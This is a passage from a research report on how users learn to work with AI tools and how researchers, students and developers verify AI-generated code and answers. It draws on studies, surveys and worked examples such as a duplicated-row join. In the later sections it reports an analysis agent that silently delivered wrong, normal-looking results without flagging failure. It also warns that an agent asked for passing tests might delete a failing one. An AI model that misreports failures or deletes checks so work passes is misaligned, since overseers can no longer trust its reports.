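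Users also didn't converge on a common style, as they might if practice taught everyone the same lesson. People who varied their phrasing more at the beginning stayed longer, but either experimenting helped them or curious people may be slower to leave. Phrasing is also a narrow measure of skill, because a person can open every request the same way and still learn to attach better files. Users began to vary their phrasing again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which suggests that people respond to a change in the tool.

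### Fuller instructions, fewer visible checks

*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. Claude recorded whether each conversation showed each of 11 behaviours of skilled users, including stating a goal, giving examples and checking facts. The 11 are the behaviours that can be seen in a chat, out of 24 in a framework that two professors developed with Anthropic.

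In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced something like a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave fuller instructions in these conversations but questioned the results less.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced such an item |
| --- | --- |
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Built on earlier exchanges | +9.7 points |
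| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

Anthropic suggests that a polished document may look as if it needs no checking, which fits what happened to the BCG consultants. But the conversations don't show what users did elsewhere. A programmer who runs the code, finds it works and closes the chat leaves the same record as one who never runs it. Some of the things Claude makes, such as a web page design, also contain few facts to check. The result is good evidence that people challenge Claude less in the chat when it makes something for them, but only weak evidence that they check less overall.

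The study also found that in 85.7% of conversations, users built on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first answer. Users in these conversations showed an average of 2.67 other skilled behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. They were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation and describes iteration as the strongest correlate of the other behaviours.

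Longer conversations would produce much of this pattern even if every user had the same habits, because each extra message is another chance to show a behaviour. For example, a user with a 5% chance of questioning the reasoning in any one message is more likely to do so at least once in a longer conversation.

> P(at least once in 2 messages) = 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%
>
> P(at least once in 10 messages) = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

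The longer conversation is four times as likely to contain the behaviour. The definitions also overlap, since someone who asks Claude to explain its last answer is already building on an earlier exchange. Counting behaviours per message would correct for conversation length but not for the overlapping definitions.

Conversation length is less likely to explain why users questioned documents and code less often. Users built on earlier exchanges more often in those conversations, which should have given them more chances to question the results.

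### More freedom for agents, and more interruptions

Experienced users of coding agents more often let them act without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions in Claude Code, which by default asked the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could turn on full auto-approval to let the agent work without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%.

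More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

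Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. People who approve each step have less need to interrupt because they can refuse a step they don't like. The rise in interruptions is evidence that at least some people who turn off approvals still watch the agent. It isn't evidence that they catch more mistakes than they would by approving each step, and some may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

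The users with the most sessions are also unusual. The analysis includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day, weekends included. They were probably professional developers or very keen amateurs, and may have preferred to work this way from the start. Part of the increase may also come from people changing a default setting once they discovered they could.

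Auto-approval is now a poorer sign of experience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of approval requests, and that in August an automated check replaced those requests by default on individual and team plans.

### Requests that leave more unsaid

Ordinary ChatGPT users seem to say less about what they want than they used to. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. A user who might once have written "translate this to English" could now write "to English", or paste in a text with no instruction. The share of requests with polite expressions also fell, from 16.2% to 10.9%.

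Some of the change came from follow-up messages, which were more common in the 2025 sample and can rely on the earlier conversation. But the share also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%, a difference that chance would rarely produce in samples of this size.

Users may still be following the advice to put every requirement in one message. Šekrst and Karlić recorded whether a prompt named the action, and a prompt can leave that out while containing everything else the model needs. Someone who pastes in a function and its error message has supplied the important context and hardly needs to add "fix this". Leaving out the verb is riskier when pasting in an essay, because the user may want a summary, a grade or a correction.

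The researchers think users have learned how much a model can infer. They acknowledge that their data can't distinguish this from a change in who uses ChatGPT, because its audience grew enormously between the two years. They looked for the habits of people without technical training. A small sample linked to a forum where users discuss prompting showed the opposite trend, towards more explicit requests. If the difference holds in a larger sample, averages over all users would hide opposite trends in two groups.

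### Adapting to a better model

An experiment from December 2023 gives firmer evidence that people adjust to a model, though it involved pictures instead of text. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts. Random assignment kept early adopters from clustering in one group. Each person saw a target picture and had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to write a prompt that reproduced it. The best-performing fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of the $4 base payment.

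The researchers used a model that compares images to score how closely each generated picture matched the target. People with DALL-E 3 scored higher and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The researchers then reran everyone's prompts on both models to find out how much of the gain came from the prompts.

| Whose prompts | Run on | Score compared with DALL-E 2 users on DALL-E 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
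| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020, within the range of chance |
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on DALL-E 3 produced 0.0084 of the improvement, or 51%. The rest came from how people using DALL-E 3 had changed their prompts. Those prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so the users had learned that the new model could use more detail, rather than simply getting better at describing pictures.

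The even split is imprecise. The published significance level for the prompts' contribution implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or anywhere from a small part of the total gain to most of it. The total gain was also modest, at about a fifth of the usual spread in scores. Both models are old, and the result doesn't show how much people must change their prompts for a new language model.

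Having GPT-4 rewrite prompts automatically was not a substitute for the users' own changes. GPT-4 often added details or altered the meaning, and people whose prompts it rewrote lost 58% of the benefit of using DALL-E 3. A rewriting system that knew the user wanted an exact copy might have done better.

Jahani's participants could immediately compare every result with the target, which many professionals cannot do. METR's developers had no such target, and they showed no clear improvement with practice. Practice should teach people most when they can quickly see whether an output is right.

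### Who gains from AI

The evidence suggests that experienced users do better mainly because of who they are (selection), though they also learn somewhat. Much of that learning seems to happen in the first few conversations or when a new model arrives. Even Anthropic treats length of use partly as a sign of who people are, using it as a stand-in for enthusiasm about AI in the survey analysis in its June Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026).

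Knowledge of the subject may be one thing successful users bring with them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how well each user understood the task, not how well they could program. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without knowing the programming language. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that it had succeeded and found firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes to the code.

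On similar work of similar value, novices reached that standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate knowledge or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups. Profession made little difference. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs were verified successes, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

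The gap between novices and others may be exaggerated because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests is also more likely to leave evidence in the transcript that the code passed them. If the gap is real, though, it would help explain which users stay, since people who know too little to rescue a failing session have more reason to quit.

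If experienced users succeed because of practice, latecomers can catch up by using the models, and employers can help by giving staff time to experiment. Anthropic worries that early users, who often already have well-paid technical work, could extend their lead in the meantime. If selection is the main cause, more practice will leave most of the gap, and the gains will go mainly to people who already have suitable tasks and know enough to direct the model. A company that buys accounts for everyone because its enthusiasts do well should expect weaker results from the rest of its staff.

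Better models could narrow the gap in either case. In Jahani's experiment, people who wrote weaker prompts gained more from the move to DALL-E 3 than people who wrote stronger ones.

Researchers could measure how much people can learn by training a random half of a group of newcomers and then judging everyone's finished work without relying on the chat. The BCG experiment did something similar with its prompt training, which helped only on the tasks that suited GPT-4.

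## How researchers check code written by AI

Usage records can't show how people check a model's code outside the chat. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts by researchers who program. Each account describes one recent task, how the researcher used an AI tool for it, and how they decided whether the result was acceptable.

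### Who answered, and what they asked for

The accounts come from a survey in July and August 2025. Almost all the respondents were in the United States, and 94% worked in higher education. About 41% were student research assistants and 17% were faculty. The median respondent had been programming for six years. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62%, and only seven people named Claude Code, so few of the accounts are likely to involve agents. Only people who used AI for programming were asked these questions, which leaves out anyone who had tried it and given up.

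The most common task was data handling, such as cleaning, reshaping and merging datasets, at 24% of accounts. Making or adjusting charts came next at 20%, followed by debugging (17%), mathematical and scientific computing (12%) and statistical analysis (11%). Many respondents knew what they wanted to do but not how to write it in a particular language. One usually worked in SAS, a statistics package, but needed the code in R because nobody else in the group used SAS.

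O'Brien and colleagues labelled each account with its task and the checks it mentioned, using only what the respondent had written. "I tested it" counted as running the code, unless the respondent mentioned a set of automated tests. All three researchers labelled 50 accounts and refined their definitions as they went. By the end, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. O'Brien then labelled most of the rest alone. Twenty-one accounts were too vague to label, which left 506.

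| Check | Share of the 506 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a chart | 16.2% |
| Knowledge of the field, or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asking the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% |
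| Working out the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Comparing with another AI | 0.4% |

The shares overlap because 44% of accounts mention more than one check. Documentation, known results, other people and hand calculations all provide evidence from outside the user's exchange with the model. The accounts mention these four checks 99 times in total, so at most a fifth of them include any of the four.

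These figures are minimums, because people don't write down everything they do. Elsewhere in the survey, 29% of the same respondents said they regularly used unit tests, which check small parts of a program automatically, ten times the share who mentioned automated tests in their account. Either they don't write tests for this kind of code, or they left them out of a short answer.

How people checked code depended on the task. More than half of those who made charts checked them by looking, and one called a chart "literally visually validated". That is reasonable for a change of colour, but a chart can look right when the data behind it are wrong. In 31 of 88 accounts of debugging, people mentioned only running the code. The error message may have disappeared because the model fixed the fault or because it changed something it should have left alone, and the accounts don't show which. People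 doing mathematical work were more careful, with only 7 of 59 relying on running the code alone.

### Confidence and checking

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the tool's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the output. Confidence in doing the task alone rose with programming experience, while confidence in the tool was about the same at every level. The two were equal at roughly four years of experience, below which people tended to trust the AI more than themselves.

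Beginners may be using AI for work they couldn't do alone, while experienced programmers use it to save time. If so, the people who rely on it most are the least able to notice a wrong result. Confidence in the tool didn't vary with experience, but this may be partly because participants described a recent task they had given the tool, and people rarely give tasks to a tool they distrust.

People's confidence in evaluating the output had no detectable link to the checks they reported. Its correlation with the number of checks was 0.05, and with about 460 accounts the true figure is unlikely to be above 0.14. Confidence in evaluating the output was more closely related to confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30). People may be trusting the tool instead of checking its output, although short answers that left out some checks could also hide a real link. In either case,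 you can learn little about how a colleague checked a piece of code from how confident they say they are in it.

### What running the code can miss

Running code shows whether the computer can carry it out. A missing file, a misspelt name or a function that doesn't exist will usually stop the program, but valid code that does the wrong thing will run normally.

Suppose a researcher has a table of 100 patients, with one row and one annual cost for each. They want the mean cost per patient and the clinic each patient attended. The model joins the patients to a table of visits and then takes the mean. In the visits table, 80 patients appear once and 20 appear twice. The 80 cost 200 each and the 20 cost 500 each. A join produces a row for every match, so the 20 more expensive patients now have two rows each.

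> True mean = (20 × 500 + 80 × 200) / 100 = 260
>
> Mean after the join = (40 × 500 + 80 × 200) / 120 = 300

The code produces no error message, and 300 is a plausible answer. Reading the code may not reveal the mistake either, because the same lines would be correct if every patient had visited once. To catch it, the researcher has to know whether any patients visited more than once.

*Grain Theory* (2026) calls this a fan trap and shows how to detect it before running anything. The user works out what one row represents in each table. Here, one table has a row for each patient and the other has a row for each visit, so the join will repeat any patient with several visits. Reducing the visits table to one row per patient before joining prevents this.

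The quickest check on the finished table is to count its rows. The researcher expects 100 and finds 120. But two faults can cancel out in the row count. If 20 of the lower-cost patients were missing from the visits table, an ordinary join would drop them, leaving 40 + 60 = 100 rows, as expected, and a mean of 320. Counting distinct patients would still expose the problem, because there would be only 80.

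Working out a small case by hand also catches the original fault if the case includes a repeat visit. Take one patient who cost 500 and came twice, and another who cost 200 and came once. The mean should be 350, but the code returns (500 + 500 + 200) / 3 = 400. If both patients had come once, or had cost the same, the code would have passed. Real patients chosen at random may not include a repeat visitor. Five of the 100 would include none about 32% of the time, and ten would include none about 10% of the time. Some of O'Brien's respondents checked code this way, including one who made two small data files for which the answer was easy to work out.

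A second implementation is another program, written separately to answer the same question. If it takes the mean directly from the patient table, it gives 260 instead of the first program's 300, and the researcher knows to look for a fault. If it starts with the same join, it also gives 300, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the result is correct.

Programs written by models share faults like this far more often than they would by chance. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, then combined the programs' answers by majority vote. With five programs, voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved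 only about a quarter of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

The programs also failed together more often on unusual inputs, which may include a repeat visitor. Human programmers have a similar problem. Nogueira and colleagues cite a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams wrote programs that often failed on the same inputs. A second implementation is therefore more informative if it uses a different method as well as being written by a different author.

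Some faults could pass all three checks. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that selects patients by the date of their visit when the study calls for the date of diagnosis. The table can still have one row per patient, and the arithmetic can still be correct. To catch this error, the researcher has to compare the selection rule in the code with the one in the study plan.

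### Why tests by the same model are weak evidence

If the model that wrote the faulty join also writes a test for it, and gets the expected answer by running its own code, the test will require a mean of 300. It will pass until someone corrects the join, and then it will fail.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much a model's own code influences its tests. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs for standard coding tasks, and kept the programs that ran but gave wrong answers. Each model then wrote tests, either continuing the conversation in which the faulty code appeared or starting a new one with only the task description. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

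When the models wrote tests after seeing the faulty code, the tests caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the models worked from the description alone. Giving them the description along with the code barely helped, so they seem to have relied on the code once they could see it. Asking them to reason step by step or review their tests didn't remove the disadvantage. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests when it had to review them, but still caught fewer faults than when it worked from the description alone.

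The tests usually ran more than 95% of the lines in the programs, whichever way the models wrote them. High coverage, meaning that the tests run most of the code, is therefore poor evidence that they would catch a mistake. In the patient example, a single test with one visit per patient could run every line and still miss the fault.

Both detection rates would probably be higher on ordinary faults, because Konstantinou and colleagues chose, for each task, the faulty program that was hardest to catch. But the comparison still supports writing tests before the code, as Willison has his agents do, preferably in a separate session. Even then, the same model writes both the tests and the code, so the tests aren't fully independent.

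A test is independent when its expected answer comes from outside the model, for example from a published result or an older program that people already trust. The model can still write the rest of the test. A researcher who has worked out that two patients should average 350 can give the model that number. They can also state a rule that must hold for any data, such as one row per patient in the joined table.

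The user should also see the tests that failed along the way. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey of research, warns that discarding tests that fail on the current code can throw away the ones that expose its faults. An agent told to deliver a set of passing tests might delete the only one that expected 350.

### How students' checks vary by subject

Students in a computing course reported far more checking than the researchers did. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (Nizamani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed 211 undergraduates through seven assignments in autumn 2025. After each assignment, the students chose from a short list of ways they might have checked the model's output. Students who had used a model reported no checking in only about 3% of their responses.

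| Assignment | Used testing | Used web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms: packing the most valuable items within a weight limit | 87.8% | Not stated |
| Web development: an interactive table | 57.6% | 49.4% |
| Machine learning: a spam filter | 30.6% | 47.1% |
| Human–computer interaction: a report on how usable a design is | 27.5% | 56.0% |

Testing varied with the kind of work. Students looked for outside information more often when checking a report on a design, because it has no right answer that a program can check, as an algorithm does. Between 71% and 82% of students said they had used their own reasoning, with no clear difference between assignments. Researchers described a similar pattern in their own work, saying they mostly checked charts by eye and more often checked mathematics in several ways.

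The figure for algorithms is partly due to the assignment's instructions, which required students to write tests. Each subject also had only one assignment, so a different machine-learning task might have led to much more testing.

The gap between students and researchers is hard to interpret. A list reminds people of checks they might not mention in their own words, and may tempt them to tick one they hardly used. The students also knew the survey was part of a course that taught them to assess a model's reliability. The study doesn't measure whether their checks found errors, so it can't show that the students were better at checking than the researchers.

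### Newer evidence from scientific code

O'Brien and colleagues write that their findings describe a period in computing that has already passed. Scientists who use agents that test their own code may spend less time devising checks and more time judging whether the agents' checks were good enough.

Agents still produce wrong answers that look normal. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those it delivered a normal-looking result without reporting a failure. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. An agent merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so every row in one ranking was paired with every row in the other, producing a tidy table with 25 rows instead of five.

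Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR that records facts about each table, such as its row count, and blocks some suspicious operations before they run. It cut the number of silent errors from 405 to 289. Mistakes in transforming data fell most, from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%. Choosing the wrong data or scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, probably because that choice depends on what the question means. One of RADAR's rules blocks merging tables without a matching column. The patient join has a matching column, so this rule wouldn't stop it, but the agent would have the count of 120 rows in its records.

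*Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a row count would not have helped. The researchers had models prepare data from a long-running study of young people in England. They used models small enough to run on a personal computer, because privacy rules often forbid sending such data to an outside company. The best, Gemma 4 31B, fully completed 75% of the tasks. The weakest that produced usable data, Ministral 3 14B, completed 38%.

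Ministral's scripts ran without warnings, and its variables looked well formed, but it had recorded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. In the correct data, people in paid work at 19 had an average income at 32 about £39 lower than other people's. In Ministral's version, it was about £11 higher, though the uncertainty range included zero. The researchers found the mistake only by comparing the data cell by cell with a version that people had prepared. Testing the code on a small example with one missing income could also have caught it. Gemma's data gave exactly the right result in all six analyses that the researchers repeated.

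Agents can do more of the checking when a trusted answer already exists. Anthropic's *long running Claude* describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to write a new version of a program that cosmologists use for numerical predictions. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing*, small errors in such a program can spread to later results, so the post recommends comparing the agent's work with an existing program or set of tests. Researchers preparing a new dataset usually have no finished version to compare against, so they must supply the small test cases and expected answers themselves.

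## Surveys of how often professionals check AI output

The researchers in O'Brien's study each described a single task, so their accounts don't show how often they accept output without checking it. Surveys can cover habits, and in three from 2026, software developers reported how much they trust AI or how they check it. Stack Overflow, which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, published its *Developer Survey 2026* in October. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, published the *State of Code Developer Survey report*. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents.

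| Survey | Who answered | Who ran it | What the question covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Overflow | 30,903 people, of whom 14,304 answered the question on trust | A company that licenses programmers' answers to AI developers | How much they trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" at work | 48% trust it when they can easily verify it; 7% trust it even for important decisions |
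| Sonar | 1,149 people in technology jobs who had used AI at work in the past year | A company that sells code checking | Whether they fully trust AI code to work correctly, and whether they verify it before committing it | 96% don't fully trust it; 48% always verify it |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 users of coding agents, in August and September 2026 | University researchers | How they review an agent's code | 63% compare it with the requirements, 56% inspect the changes, 38% rely on automated tests |

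In Stack Overflow's survey, 48% is the share of people whose trust depends on an easy check. Sonar's survey coincidentally reports the same figure for people who say they always check before committing code (saving a change to the project's history).

### The jump in trust from 31% to 87%

Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. Nearly all of that jump comes from a change in the question. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output, and people answered on a scale that included "somewhat" and "highly" trusting it. In 2026 they chose one of these statements:

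| Answer in 2026 | Share |
| --- | --- |
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or doesn't use AI tools | 0.5% |

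The 87% is the sum of the first four rows. A developer who thinks AI is often wrong, and so tests everything it writes, might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 but could pick the first statement in 2026 and count as trusting AI.

Other ways of adding up the answers give very different results. If trust means relying on AI for many tasks, the 2026 figure is 23%, below the 29% in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). If it means relying on AI for important decisions, the figure is 7%. None of these totals matches the old scale, so the two surveys can't show whether trust rose or fell.

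The starting figure of 31% is also doubtful, because Stack Overflow gave 29% in 2025. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) does include a figure of 31%, but it is the share of developers who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024. That figure may have ended up in the 2026 summary by mistake.

Stack Overflow also asks whether people view AI tools favourably, and that question changed less, so it gives a better idea of how attitudes moved. According to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), 59.7% had a favourable view in 2025 and 20.4% had an unfavourable one. In 2026 the figures were 62.0% and 21.5%. Liking a tool isn't the same as trusting it, but it would be odd for trust almost to triple while both of these figures barely moved.

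The pool of respondents also changed, shrinking from more than 49,000 in 2025 to about 31,000 in 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's website, blog or email list, and that the 2026 survey no longer asked whether they were developers by profession. A different mix of countries could also shift the average. Among the ten countries with the most respondents in 2025, trust ranged from 22% in Germany to 56% in India. Even a sample made up entirely of Indian developers would have fallen far short of 87%, so a change in who answered can't explain the jump.

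The earlier fall in trust, from 40% to 29%, needs some of the same caution. Stack Overflow writes that a neutral option added in 2025 redistributed the answers, which would have lowered trust even if nobody had changed their mind. But it would not have raised distrust, which rose from 31% to 46% in the same year, so I think at least part of the decline was real.

Stack Overflow also reports, as evidence of how people verify AI's answers, that 93% want it to cite sources. That figure includes everyone who called sources very important, important or somewhat important. It measures what people want from a model, not whether they open the sources it cites.

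### What "fully" and "always" do to Sonar's figures

Sonar's two main results depend heavily on the words "fully" and "always". Anyone who expects an occasional bug doesn't "fully" trust AI code, and few developers would fully trust a colleague's code by that standard. A developer who checks 19 changes out of 20 doesn't "always" check. This wording counts mildly sceptical developers as distrustful and fairly careful ones as not checking enough, which makes the gap between distrust and checking look as wide as possible.

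Even so, if 4% of developers fully trust AI code and 52% don't always verify it, most of those who sometimes skip verification don't fully trust the code.

> Share who don't fully trust AI code and don't always verify it ≥ 52% − 4% = 48%

About half of Sonar's respondents therefore sometimes commit code they have some reason to doubt. The two percentages don't measure how often they do so.

News coverage made the result sound worse. The headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* replaces "not always" with the claim that nearly half of developers "don't check AI-generated code", and adds that 38% blame the time it takes. The 38% told Sonar that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, which isn't the same as saying they skip it for that reason.

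ITPro also mentions an earlier survey by the software company Cloudsmith, in which 67% said they actively review code before deploying it. That is 19 points above Sonar's figure, but "actively review" is easier to agree with than "always verify", and deployment comes later than committing. A developer who commits unchecked code but reviews it before release could truthfully answer yes to Cloudsmith and no to Sonar.

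Sonar has a commercial interest in the finding, and its *Developer Survey report* goes straight from the results to the company's product, SonarQube. SonarQube users were more likely to report fewer defects, which may be because the product works or because teams that already care about defects tend to buy it. The 48% could still be accurate, but Sonar's interest is a reason to prefer a survey with more detailed questions, run by an organization with nothing to sell.

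### Developers who supervise agents

Wu and colleagues asked developers which methods they use and let them choose more than one. Besides the methods in the table above, 53% focused on understanding the approach behind the changes, 21% relied on another developer and 12% on another AI tool. About 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, which is close to Sonar's 48%, although the question and the sample were different.

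At the same time, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Many of them still review code in some way. They can compare the result with the request, or inspect the diff (the lines an agent added and removed), without reading every line closely. But the most popular methods depend on the reader's attention, and 51% of respondents said it was hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Only 38% relied on tests, which is a little surprising because a good automated test can catch a problem that the reader misses.

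An agent also does things that never appear in its code, such as running a command that deletes data or opening a file of passwords. Wu and colleagues asked how often people approve seven types of action without looking closely, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among people who carefully reviewed the code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible, and people were more careful with passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often let an agent read without close review. Still, a survey limited to code will miss much of what needs checking.

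The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn and Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and offered $6 each. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions after checking for AI-generated answers and other problems. Most of the rejected submissions were incomplete, duplicated or finished too quickly. Five respondents identified themselves as bots or language models, and one discarded response included an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". The strict screening makes the remaining answers more believable, but it also selects people patient enough to spend at least 12 or 13 minutes on a questionnaire, who may well be more patient with code too.

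### Managers, marketers and other office workers

Outside programming, the evidence is thinner. Wu and colleagues cite *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. People who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Critical thinking is broader than checking, and it is unclear which causes which. Confidence may make people check less, or people may give AI easy tasks, where confidence is justified and little thought is needed.

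In November 2026, the market research company GWI published a survey of business leaders in the United Kingdom. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that 81% use AI daily or almost daily, and that 56% had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. The consequences mentioned included delayed decisions (36%), customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%).

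The 56% is a share of leaders, not of decisions, so it includes a leader who made 200 good decisions with AI and one bad one. It leaves out leaders who acted on a wrong figure and never found out. It also doesn't show that the leaders in the 56% skipped the check, since some may have checked and missed the error.

In a smaller survey that asked directly about checking, 27% of 75 senior marketing leaders said they always review AI output before using it, and 12% said they rarely or almost never do (Salivio, 2026, *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds*). Even if Reading Room, the agency behind the survey, had chosen them at random, the sample is so small that the true share who always review could easily be anything from 18% to 38%. Marketers may really check less than developers do, but they may also use AI for more things that hardly need checking, such as slogan ideas.

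Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* describes a poll of 1,000 British decision-makers for UnlikelyAI, an AI company, and puts the cost of checking and redoing AI's work at up to £29 billion a year for large firms. UnlikelyAI complains of too much checking, whereas Sonar, which sells checking tools, warns of too little. Both could be right, because a workforce can spend many hours checking and still let unchecked work through. But the £29 billion isn't all waste if it includes time spent catching real errors.

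### Checking one AI with another

Some leaders in GWI's survey use one AI to fact-check another's answer, and 12% of the developers Wu studied rely on another AI tool to review code. This costs little and takes a minute or two. How much it helps depends more on whether the two models make the same mistakes than on how good the second one is.

Suppose a manager has 100 yes-or-no questions about contracts, such as whether a customer may cancel early. Two models each get 20 wrong. The manager accepts an answer when both models agree and reads the contract when they don't.

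| How the models' errors are related | Questions on which they agree | Wrong answers among those | Error rate when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | 68 | 4 | 6% |
| The second model repeats 14 of the first one's 20 errors | 88 | 14 | 16% |
| Identical | 100 | 20 | 20% |

If the errors are unrelated, the second model is wrong on a fifth of the first model's 20 errors, so only four get through. If the second model repeats most of them, agreement lowers the error rate only from 20% to 16%. The manager can't tell which case applies by looking at the answers. The second case feels better even though it is worse, because the models agree more often and leave fewer contracts to read.

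Models can share errors because they were trained in similar ways, which probably explains why three models missed the log(4π) in Schwartz's calculation. They may also get the same ambiguous question or lack the same document. If a manager asks two models with web search for a competitor's revenue, and the top search result confuses pounds with dollars, both can report the wrong figure and cite the same page. A different model is a better choice than a second copy of the same one, as in Nogueira's experiment, but its opinion is not fully independent.

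A second model adds most when it has different evidence from the first. If the first relied on the web, the second could read the competitor's published accounts. If the first did a calculation in words, the second could run it. Asking the second model the original question in a new conversation, without the first answer, also helps, because that answer could mislead it as the faulty code misled Konstantinou's models.

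When a question has many possible answers, such as a sum of money, agreement between two models can be stronger evidence that they are right. Models that err for unrelated reasons will rarely reach the same wrong number. If they do, they probably used the same source or misread the question in the same way, so the user should check for both.

Disagreement between the models is useful but creates work. In the middle row of the table, the models disagree on 12 questions, and the first model was right on six of them. Someone has to read all 12 contracts to find out which six. This may be worthwhile, since it is much quicker than reading 100. It is a poor arrangement if the manager used to read every contract and now reads only those 12, because the 14 errors the models share then go unnoticed.

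### Why people who distrust AI don't always check it

People who don't fully trust AI can still reasonably leave some outputs unchecked. A developer might think 5% of outputs are wrong, but in the worked example at the start of the report, a ten-minute check was worth making only if the error rate was above about 9%. Some of the people in Sonar's survey who distrust AI output but don't always check it are therefore behaving sensibly. Others might skip a check because of the time it takes, the volume of output, a deadline, low stakes or overconfidence, though the evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

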